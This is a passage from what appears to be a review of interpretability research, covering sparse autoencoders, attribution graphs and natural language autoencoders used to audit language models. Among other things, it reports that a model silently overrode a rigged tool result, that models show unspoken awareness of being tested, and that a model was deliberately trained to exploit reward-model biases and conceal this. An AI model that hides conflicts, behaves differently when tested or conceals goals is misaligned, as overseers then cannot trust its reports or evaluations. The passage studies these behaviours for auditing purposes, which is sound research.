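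Two changes made features recur much more often. The first is a penalty on total activity, which favours the single aligned feature because 10 is less than 6.25 + 6.25. It raised the share of top-50 features in GPT-2 that recurred from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no loss of accuracy. The second is to remove the dominant direction before training and add it back afterwards, which also reduced the error on the remaining variance by up to a third. Even then, only 44% to 68% of features across the whole dictionary recurred.

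*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) is more reassuring about the rest. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that many features reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none. Removing the unstable features did little harm. These features are active less often, and their labels more often mention word fragments or punctuation. This can be consistent with Delisle and Tan's results because the features that combine to form the dominant direction make up only about 1% of a dictionary, so they can fill the top of a ranking while hardly affecting the averages that Gerasimov and colleagues report.

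The unstable features also span nearly the same region of activation space in every run. Their instability means that the individual features, which an explainer labels, partly reflect the starting point of training, but it doesn't mean that the SAE has missed something. Luo and colleagues don't report whether the same meta-neurons would reappear in a second GLP.

For SAEs, a lower reconstruction error doesn't reliably mean a more useful dictionary. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) trained 15 SAEs of different sizes and sparsity on a network that processes images of the sky, and used them to steer it. Thirteen did worse than steering with the difference between the average activations of two groups of examples. Reconstruction quality did not predict which SAEs would steer well, and three that differed only in their random seed scored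 62.8%, 63.9% and 45.5%. The test covered only one target in one unusual network, but it suggests that the link Luo and colleagues found between loss and usefulness may not hold for every generator of activations.

### Training data and larger dictionaries

The features an SAE learns depend on its training text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared SAEs trained on text from a single domain with Gemma Scope, a large public collection of SAEs trained on general text. At the same sparsity, the single-domain SAEs explained about 15% to 20% more of the variance.

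An SAE can be useful on text unlike its training data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on GPT-4o's activations on pre-training documents, to study later versions of the model in chats. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that features from a base model help to explain why its chat version refuses requests. But some of the selected features were hard to interpret, and the paper recommends training SAEs on chat activations. These studies show that general features can carry over, but they can't show which features an SAE lacks because they weren't needed to represent its training text.

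Larger dictionaries recover more features, roughly in order from most to least common. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model this as an allocation problem. If each feature is either on or off, the best SAE with a dictionary of size N learns the N most common features. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^(−1.5), as in their simulations, then reaching features ten times rarer takes a dictionary 10^(1/1.5) ≈ 4.6 times as large.

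The problem could be much worse if some features are not simply on or off. For example, the days of the week seem to lie on a circle. An SAE can cover a circle with 4 directions, or more accurately with 8 or 24. If the circle is common enough, adding directions there reduces the error more than learning a rare feature would. In one simulation with a single feature of this kind, an SAE with 100 million features discovered only 3 million distinct features.

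Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs are in this situation. In their experiments with artificial data, the problem disappeared when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, because extra directions soon stopped helping. It is also unclear whether a large enough dictionary would explain everything. According to the survey on superposition, earlier researchers fitted the error of SAEs on Gemma 2 9B with a power law plus a constant, the same form as the GLP's curve, but could not identify the constant's source. Unpredictable noise accounts for at least part of the GLP's constant. An SAE receives the activation without noise, so if its constant is real, it reflects something in the activations that more features of the same kind will not recover.

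## Testing an explanation on the network itself

A generator can reconstruct a network's activations well without showing what the network does with them. Researchers can test an explanation by changing an activation while the network is running and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. The result of this *intervention* comes from the network itself, so a fluent but false explanation can fail.

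### Dallas, Texas and Sacramento

Given the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Austin". It may first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it may simply have memorized that Dallas goes with Austin. The answer is the same either way. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for the intermediate step as follows:

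1. They trained a *replacement model* that imitates the network's MLP layers with 30 million features, only a few of which are active on any one text.
2. For this prompt, they calculated how much each active feature contributes to the others and to the answer. The result, an *attribution graph*, had a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin", alongside a shortcut.
3. They labelled the features and sorted them into groups before running any intervention, so the results could not influence the labels.
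4. They ran the original network again, pushed the activity of one group below zero, and recorded what changed.

Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the network answered with the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the network continue with words that were not capitals.

The researchers then replaced the intermediate step, Texas, with California. They found the California features by running the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones in the Dallas prompt, the network answered "Sacramento". If it had relied only on a memorized link between Dallas and Austin, the answer should have stayed the same.

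### Features from a replacement, answers from the original

The "Texas" features belong to the replacement model, but the original network produced the output "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld consider this kind of test the best available standard for explanations, because a replacement that misrepresented the original would tend to predict effects that do not occur. They add that the test is not completely independent of the replacement model, which determines which features researchers can change.

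Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the method in detail in *Circuit Tracing*. They change the chosen features over a range of layers and hold the rest of the computation in that range fixed. Agreement with the graph inside the range is therefore automatic, so only effects after the range, especially on the output, count as evidence. They usually try several ranges and use the one with the largest effect, which makes a successful result more likely.

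Their largest replacement for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, not counting the easiest ones. They correct the replacement to match the original exactly on a given prompt, but the two can still respond differently to an intervention. One layer after the same intervention, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and the differences grew in later layers.

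An intervention can support a general explanation without supporting its details. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to compute 36 + 59 by working out the last digit and the approximate size of the sum separately. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98, as if the network had kept the tens digit and added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, from 6 plus 6, but it gave 91. The two separate paths seem to be real, but this explanation of the last digit is wrong or incomplete.

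### Sufficient explanations and faithful ones

Šekrst and Geld use the Texas case to distinguish two properties of an explanation. An explanation is *sufficient* if it has enough information to recover the activation, which the reconstruction score of a natural language autoencoder measures. It is *faithful* if the internal state actually plays the role the explanation assigns to it in producing the output.

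"The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, so a reconstructor that recovers only the idea of Texas would score them equally. But only the phrase that mentions Dallas helps to explain how the network got to Austin.

The reconstructor can still help test faithfulness, because it can turn any edited sentence into an activation. Šekrst and Geld suggest changing one claim in an explanation and reconstructing both versions. If the reconstructions are the same, the score didn't support the claim. If they differ, researchers can add the difference to the network's internal state and check whether the output changes as the claim predicts.

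### Changing "rabbit" to "mouse"

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already used this method on a rhyme. Claude Opus 4.6 received the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The verbalizer's explanation at the line break mentioned a rabbit several times, which suggested that the network had planned the rhyme before starting the second line.

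The researchers rewrote the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". If R is the reconstructor, the difference between the two versions is

Δ = R(edited explanation) − R(original explanation)

They then steered the network with this difference at strength α, changing its activation h at the line break to

h + α · ‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

Taking a difference removes any error that the reconstructor makes equally on both versions.

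At a strength of 0.5 or more, the network stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the intervention worked in only about half of the attempts, and some lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers replaced the whole activation with the edited reconstruction, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, with an autoencoder trained at the layer where earlier work had located the plan. A failed intervention doesn't prove that an explanation is false, because the researchers may have intervened at the wrong layer.

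A test can also succeed for a less interesting reason. The edited explanation contained the word "mouse", so the edit may simply have made that word more likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoided this problem in another experiment. A system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations, without mentioning any particular answer, and the network gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector of activations. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

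They conclude that the explanation had captured a belief that influenced the network's choice. Šekrst and Geld think the evidence supports only a weaker conclusion, because adding the vector may work like telling the network in a prompt that even numbers are penalized. The experiment shows that the state affects the choice. But the state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, and the edit would have the same effect in each case.

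### A language bug and a rigged tool

During an audit before the release of Opus 4.6, natural language autoencoders helped to explain two faults that researchers then investigated by other means.

Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case where it answered in Russian, the explanations referred to Russian before the prompt mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then counted mentions of languages in the explanations for five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The explanations named the right language long before the model began to write in it, and they almost never named other foreign languages.

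This made the researchers suspect that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. They searched the training data without using the verbalizer and found such examples, so the result could not be a plausible fabrication by the verbalizer. The most direct test of whether these examples caused the fault would be to train the model without them.

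In the other case, a user gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the explanations, the model had already worked out the answer while reading the problem and relied on that answer. The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy, but not that it had planned to deceive.

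Attribution graphs supported this account. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active before the model called the tool, and the model attended more strongly to its own result than to the tool's. These graphs also rely on a learned model, called a replacement model, and Lindsey and colleagues treat them as hypotheses until an intervention confirms them. But a replacement model doesn't write prose and is unlikely to reproduce an explanation that the verbalizer made up, so agreement between the graphs and the verbalizer is still useful evidence.

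### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Safety tests are less informative if a model recognizes them and behaves differently as a result. Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but it might also suspect one without saying so. Nobody can observe unwritten suspicion directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the autoencoder's measurements changed in situations where the suspicion should become stronger or weaker.

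For each conversation, they took explanations at 50 random tokens of the model's responses and had another language model judge whether each one mentioned a test. They counted the conversation as showing awareness if at least one explanation mentioned a test. The judge agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of the 186 explanations they also judged by hand.

| Manipulation | Result | What else may have changed |
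|---|---|---|
| Compare 16 evaluations with real use | Awareness above 5% on 10 evaluations, against 4% for coding sessions from real use | Topic, layout and style |
| Steer the network towards or away from test awareness | Awareness rose and fell as expected on all six evaluations | Anything else the steering vector represents |
| Rewrite prompts to look more realistic | Awareness was equal or lower on all 11 evaluations, often within the noise | Layout and wording |

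On seven of the ten evaluations above 5%, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The 4% for real coding sessions comes from two of 50 conversations, both about designing evaluations.

Flagging a conversation when even one of its 50 explanations is positive also makes the measure sensitive to errors. If errors were independent and affected one explanation in 1,000, the procedure would wrongly flag about 5% of conversations (1 − 0.999^50). The researchers recommend using the measure only for comparisons, not to estimate how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

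The autoencoder can also miss a suspicion that the model writes down. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the measured awareness was lower than what the model expressed in writing. This is partly because the measurement sampled only 50 tokens from a response several thousand tokens long. But explanations of the tokens right next to the written suspicion did not mention it either.

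Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state distinguishes tests from real use. They object that the experiments don't show this state to be a belief about being tested. A state that represents an artificial prompt, or the layout of a benchmark question, would change in the same way under all three manipulations.

Some details of the study partly support this objection. One rewrite turned a chemistry question with lettered options into a casual message from someone working in a lab, which made the prompt more realistic but also removed the usual test layout. The researchers also counted explanations such as "Consistent with swebench task format" as awareness, though these might only mean that the model recognized a type of coding problem. Layout is a less likely explanation for the steering results, because the prompts stayed the same and the steering vector came from comparing a prompt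 that announced a test with a matched prompt that did not. But the verbalizer may have reported the vector the researchers added, which wouldn't show how the model normally uses that state.

Research with probes has found a similar problem. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) reports that linear probes for test awareness in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model may respond to the prompt's layout instead of its context. However, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes a result in which training on pairs that separate layout from context recovered a signal for context. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) also suggests that layout matters less in larger models, which would weaken the objection for a model like Opus 4.6.

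The grading rules in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) separate noticing that a question looks like an exam question from believing that someone is evaluating the model. Applying this distinction to the explanations would make the measurements more precise. A better test of the verbalizer would also include artificial prompts that are not tests and realistic prompts that are tests. If the measure followed how artificial a prompt was, rather than whether it was a test, the objection would be right.

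### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

Researchers can test an explanation of ordinary behaviour by changing the prompt. *Would this change your answer?* used this method to measure how much three tools that read activations help predict a network's behaviour.

In one example, Gemma 3 27B explained a function called randomNum, whose two inputs were named "max" and "min". The function adds "min" to a random number, so its result can exceed "max". For instance, randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma wrote that it returned 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the inputs were named "a" and "b".

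An agent, Claude Opus 4.6, found thousands of such behaviours, mostly in real conversations with chatbots, and typically tried 10 to 15 edits for each. The researchers used these experiments to make claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. After filtering out unclear cases, they had 1,294 claims about Gemma.

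A second agent, the predictor, read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. It could also call one of the tools up to five times, but it could not run the edited prompt or change the network's activations. The table shows the AUC, where guessing again scores 0.5.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With SAE |
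|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved the predictions, and two of them made Gemini's clearly worse. Across different numbers of calls and tokens, Opus's AUC ranged from 0.012 below to 0.004 above its AUC when reading only the conversation. The tools did not help with a second target network, Qwen3 8B, either.

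The predictors did use the tools' output. With the autoencoder, Opus became more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

The explanations often mentioned both the edited detail and the behaviour, but they said that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims. Weaker hints of causation appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to a prediction based on the conversation raised the AUC by only 0.001.

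An explanation can be relevant and still misleading. A user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The explanations at that point were about famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor concluded that changing the default would make no difference. But the change stopped Gemma from looking up xqc. The explanations had the right subject but did not include the reason Gemma used that name.

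This result is not evidence against interventions, because the predictors could not use them. It also may not apply to networks that researchers have trained to hide something, where a hidden word can stand out because it appears nowhere in the prompt. The study chose behaviours whose causes can be found by changing the prompt, so the conversation may already have contained most of the useful clues, and nobody knows how well a perfect tool would have done.

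*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) also argues that researchers should connect activations to behaviour, but finds that a better reconstruction of activations does not necessarily give a better reconstruction of behaviour. It suggests using activation-based methods to locate the internal states through which a change affects the output.

### Hypotheses that nobody proposed

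The predictors were given every hypothesis and did not have to come up with their own. A common defence of verbalizers is that they help researchers propose hypotheses, even if those hypotheses have to be tested in other ways. *Would this change your answer?* therefore also examined four findings from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, including the language bug, the rigged tool and the planned rhyme. The researchers described each behaviour without its cause and asked two older Claude models for their five best guesses, ten times each.

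For every model and behaviour, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least six of the ten attempts. For the language bug, Claude Opus 4.1 included the faulty training examples in its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in six. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. Still, the autoencoder does not seem to have been needed to find these four hypotheses.

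Someone found the answer in each of these cases, so they can't show how often verbalizers and ordinary language models both miss it. An intervention can expose a wrong claim, as the failed test in the toy network did, but it can't supply a hypothesis that neither the generator nor the researcher has considered. Even in the California experiment, someone still had to think of running the Oakland prompt.

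Attribution graphs at least show where something is missing, because they include *error nodes*, which stand for the difference between the replacement model and the original. But Ameisen and colleagues explain that researchers can't interpret these nodes. When they scrambled the spelling in a request for malicious software, almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes. The network refused, but the graph could not show how it had recognized the request. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

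Inactive features are easier to overlook because they leave no error. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer, and recognizing a famous name suppresses them. When the model wrongly answers a question, the important fact may be that these features were inactive, but a graph normally shows only active ones. Ameisen and colleagues can add an inactive feature to the graph if they already suspect it matters. They found the features in this example by comparing questions about Michael Jordan with questions about an invented "Michael Batkin".

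Researchers who know what a tool leaves out can sometimes work around it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced its answer, "B", to a feature on the correct option, but did not show how the model identified that option as correct. Ameisen and colleagues knew that their graphs do not explain why a network attends to one token instead of another, so they investigated that part by hand. They found three features that seem to mark correct answers, and interventions showed that these features were crucial.

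## Finding what the explaining model was not taught

To refute the claim that the generator's ability limits what anyone can understand about a network, people would have to discover something that the target network has learned and the generator has not. A few experiments come close. How close depends mostly on what the generator had learned before it began explaining, which is easy to overlook.

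### A network with a hidden motive

When companies train a chatbot, they usually score its answers with a *reward model*, a second network that imitates human ratings. Researchers at Anthropic gave a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 a hidden goal of scoring well with such models. They first trained it on text that included documents about an invented paper, attributed to an Oxford research group, which lists 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some are harmless, such as favoring recipes with chocolate, but others are harmful, such as disfavoring advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the network to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal this.

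Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate this network. The agent succeeded if its report established that the network had learned that its odd habits exploited known errors of reward models. Depending on the run, the agent could talk to the network, search its training data, and use an SAE or a natural language autoencoder. Both autoencoders worked on the same layer and had been trained only on generic text, which did not include the documents about the invented paper.

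According to Anthropic, agents with the autoencoder but no training data won 12% to 15% of the time. Without the autoencoder, they won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the network to show one of its habits, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, and the explanations of that answer described the habit as a known bias of reward models. The SAE revealed features for single habits, including one for chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea of a reward-model bias. Earlier work had found that an SAE helps in this audit if its training text includes the invented documents, but not otherwise.

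So the autoencoder seems to have found something that its training text lacked. But its verbalizer started as a copy of the network under investigation, which had already learned about the invented paper. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point this out, and think that the training drew out knowledge the copy already had. The SAE did not start as a copy of the network. The result is good evidence that a verbalizer can describe things its own training text never mentioned, but not that it can describe things it has never learned.

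The verbalizer may also have relied on its memory more than on the activation. Having learned about the invented paper, it could recognise chocolate in a recipe and fill in the rest from memory. However, autoencoders trained at a later layer, two thirds of the way through the network, often mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Earlier work had also found no features for reward-model bias at late layers. If these autoencoders also started as copies of the audited network, memory alone should have produced the same mentions at both layers. A more direct test would give the informed verbalizer activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 and count how often it still mentioned reward models. When Li and colleagues ran a test of this kind with their invented people, the verbalizers stated facts that only the verbalizers had learned.

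For a company that audits its own model, starting from a copy is sensible. The autoencoder's help was limited, though. At least 85% of the runs with the autoencoder and no training data failed, and the autoencoder did not significantly raise the number of individual habits the agents found. It also raised the win rate of agents that could search all of the training data, but it didn't help those that could search only the pretraining text. The agents with only the pretraining text often searched for "reward model" and found the invented paper almost at once. Agents that could also search the later training data did worse, because they expected to find the cause in that data and mostly looked there.

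### Copies that hide a word

A stricter test uses a verbalizer made from the network before it learned its secret. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* reports such a test on twelve copies of four open networks, each fine-tuned to hint at the word "moon", "ship" or "snow" without ever saying it. Verbalizers trained only on the original networks, and applied unchanged to the copies, named the hidden word in their explanations at 14% to 27% of token positions.

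On the text that was identical for all copies of a network, the explanations still named the word a copy was hiding far more often than a word hidden by another copy, which appeared at no more than 2.8% of positions. The verbalizer could not have learned from its training which copy was hiding which word. I think this is the clearest case of an explanation containing a fact about the target network that the verbalizer had not learned.

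The verbalizer had already learned the word "moon", and the activation determined which word it produced. This probably stops working when the verbalizer has not learned the word it needs, as happened with Li and colleagues' verbalizers, which never named an invented sport.

Fine-tuning can also change the activations so much that the old verbalizer misreads them. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured this on 20 copies of each of the same four networks, each hiding a different word. In the table, a shift of 0 means fine-tuning left an activation unchanged, and a shift of 1 means it moved the activation by about the typical difference between neutral prompts. The FVE columns give the change from the original network.

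| Original network | Shift, neutral prompts | FVE change, neutral prompts | Shift, prompts about the secret | FVE change, prompts about the secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.09 | +0.09 | 0.30 | +0.10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.10 | +0.05 | 0.26 | −0.02 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | +0.05 | 0.52 | −0.05 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.18 | −0.08 | 0.72 | −0.31 |

Three of the four autoencoders lost little or nothing. The one for Llama lost most on the prompts that bring out the new behaviour, which are the ones an auditor cares about. After much heavier fine-tuning, such as Qwen2.5-Coder's training on more than 5.5 trillion additional tokens, the original autoencoder became useless. Auditors therefore have to choose between a verbalizer made from the earlier network, which can't have memorised the secret but may misread the activations, and one made from the current network, which reads them well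 but also contains the secret.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues also gave the verbalizer only the difference between a copy's activation and the original network's activation on the same neutral prompt. This revealed the hidden word for most copies, often most clearly at tokens before the user's question. But the explanations mentioned "book", and to a lesser extent "song", for nearly every copy. This came from the verbalizer's own tendency to produce those words, so a correct answer of "book" is little evidence that it detected the hidden word.

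The explaining model's habits could also obscure the answer. Blasi Núñez and colleagues used the same method on three networks fine-tuned on harmful advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports, and an agent had to work out from the explanations what the fine-tuning had been about. On a scale from 1 to 5, the agent's answers scored 2.67 on average, compared with 1.80 for an agent that could only talk to the networks and 3.55 for a simpler method of comparing two networks that needs no trained verbalizer. The explanations usually opened with a label for the type of text, such as "Blog-style article tone", and mentioned the harmful subject only in passing, so the agent took the label for the main finding.

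### What a network can't say when asked

A generator may be able to put more information into an explanation than into an answer to a question. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested Qwen3 8B on three facts that help predict the next word of a text but that chatbots probably don't learn to report: the age group of a blog's author, the period when a book was written, and the first language of a person writing in English. They removed documents that gave away the answer. Then they asked Qwen for each fact in 32 wordings, giving it either the document or explanations of the activations at four to eight random tokens in the document.

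For almost every wording, Qwen answered more accurately from the explanations than from the document. The verbalizer had started as a copy of Qwen, so asking a model what it knows is a poor way to find out what it could contribute when generating explanations. The verbalizer had also learned from summaries by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the verbalizer's scores rose sharply during the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning, which used no summaries, so those summaries can't fully account for the result.

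However, Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when it read only the documents. The clues were already in the text, so they were not privileged information. The explanations put the clues into a form that Qwen could use, and an auditor with a stronger model would not have needed the explanations.

Bazzani and Mossing then trained twelve autoencoders, three of each of four designs, for 500 steps. Every score improved early on, but after step 100 the scores went in different directions, even though reconstruction kept improving. They suggest three reasons why useful information may fail to appear in an explanation:

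| Score after step 100 | Tests | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed flat | Age of the author; whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer | The activations don't contain the information |
| Fell | Period of a book; method behind an instant answer to a maths problem | Training doesn't reward the information enough |
| Kept rising | Hidden word; concept that researchers added by steering | The verbalizer hasn't yet learned to report it |

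If an activation lacks a piece of information, a better generator can't recover it from that activation, by the data processing inequality. Activations may lack the author's age, which was also harder for Opus to infer from the text than the other two facts. The test with the hint is about what Qwen would have answered without it, and an activation may contain little information about that.

But a flat score doesn't prove that the target network lacks the information, because the verbalizer may be reading the wrong activation. For six copies with a hidden word, the verbalizer named the word more reliably from an earlier layer than from layer 24, the layer it was trained on. A new version that received activations from 28 layers at once also did better on these copies. A probe that found the author's age in the same activations would show that the information was there, though a failed probe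 would not show that it was missing.

The falling scores suggest a limit of the generator's training. Bazzani and Mossing think that information that helps more with reconstruction, such as quotations, displaces information that helps less. Their version that reads the activations of twelve tokens in a row quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the usual one. A reconstructor that received only those last twelve tokens, without any explanation, reached an FVE of 0.64, against about 0.8 with this version's explanations. A verbalizer can therefore get much of its reward by copying, although this version did not score clearly worse on the other tests.

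When a judge rewarded true claims and penalised false ones for the last 50 steps of training, the explaining model's claims became considerably more accurate, and its only clear loss was in noticing steered concepts. When the judge did this throughout training, the explanations became vague and full of hedges, which also avoids false claims.

Further training can help if the verbalizer has not learned to report something. Blasi Núñez and colleagues continued training the Qwen2.5 verbalizer on activation differences from six copies, with a bonus for naming the hidden word. On seven other copies that were hiding different words, the share of explanations that named the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%, while mentions of the other copies' words mostly stayed below 2%. The original verbalizer had therefore missed information that was in the activations. The same training raised the share for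 Gemma 3 12B only from 5.9% to 10.0%, which could mean that its activations contain less of the information or that the training suited the model badly.

### Chess ideas without a name

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people might not have, unlike the Moon, ships and the eighteenth century, which already have names. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games, and plays better than any person.

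Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's activations without using a generator. Before AlphaZero moves, it explores many possible continuations of the game. They compared its activations along the continuation it preferred with those along worse ones, and looked for a direction along which the preferred continuation scores higher at every step. Of these directions, they chose the one whose components have the smallest sum of absolute values, which keeps most components at zero.

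Two filters then removed most of the candidates. The first checked whether another network could learn the concept. The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely agreed with the final one on positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of these positions, and tested it on the rest. This step eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter tried to rebuild each remaining direction from the main directions in AlphaZero's activations on human games, and again from those on its own games:

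novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

A concept passed if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error no matter how many directions the researchers used. This test removed another 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then worked on puzzles for three or four concepts each. They first solved puzzles on their own, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new ones. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept.

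| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In total, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before and 24 of 51 after. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, inviting the opponent to push a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Several moves later AlphaZero gave up its queen, which worked only because the pawn's move had exposed the opponent's king. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

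The study is small, and it counted a puzzle as solved only if the player found AlphaZero's own move. The grandmasters may also have just learned to expect surprising moves, though Schut and colleagues think this is less likely because grandmasters always look for such moves. A control group that studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions would have tested this possibility. The researchers made this comparison only for the network they taught, which learned much less from random positions.

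If the improvement is real, people learned something from a network without a model describing it, so no generator's vocabulary could have limited what they learned. But they can't easily pass it on. Schut and colleagues warn that their own descriptions may not fully capture the concepts. The method also works only on networks that rank their own alternatives, and it finds only concepts that correspond to a single direction. An auditor would usually want a statement to check, not a feeling for the network's style of play.

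### New words for a network's concepts

Hewitt and colleagues want people to coin new words for such concepts. They accept that a long enough description in existing words may be possible, but point out that houses would be hard to talk about if people had to describe one every time, and that "house" combines easily into "houseboat" and "courthouse".

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, put the idea into practice with Gemma 3 4B, a small open model:

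1. They add a new word to the model's vocabulary and give it the list of numbers that represents some unrelated existing word.
2. They collect 2,100 examples in which a request such as "Give me a ___ answer" leads to an answer of a certain kind, for instance a single sentence.
3. They adjust only the new word's numbers until the model gives such answers. Everything else in the model stays fixed.
4. They ask the model what the word means.
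5. They replace the word with the model's description and measure whether the answers still change in the same way.

The last step, plug-in evaluation, tests whether the description is right. Gemma's answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples averaged 1.2. One synonym Gemma gave for the single-sentence word was "lack". When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average fell to 15.8 sentences, so this synonym closed (42.9 − 15.8)/(42.9 − 1.2) ≈ 65% of the gap.

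Averaged over seven kinds of answer, the new words closed 92% of the gap, long descriptions closed 83%, and the first synonym the model gave closed 25%. This partly supports the objection that existing words are enough if one uses many of them. But for answers that use the word "like" very often, the new word closed the whole gap and the description closed only 32%. Gemini 2.5 Flash also condensed the long descriptions from Gemma's answers to twelve questions, so they were not entirely Gemma's own.

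A description can pass this test without making sense to people. "Lack" also shortened the answers of Gemini 2.5 Flash, from a median of 37 sentences to 4, though no English speaker would read it as a request for brevity. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. Similarly, the long description of the word for wrong answers closed 127% of the gap, more than the word itself did, but it included requests for things like "a random string of characters" and never plainly requested a wrong answer. Passing the plug-in test therefore shows that a description works on a model, but doesn't show that a person has understood the concept.

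The researchers also chose all of these concepts, and most already have ordinary names. The hardest one, answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than a reference answer, does not. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word and 28% of the time with five examples in the prompt instead. These rates measure how well the word controls Gemma's output, not whether anyone could tell from the word what makes an answer more probable.

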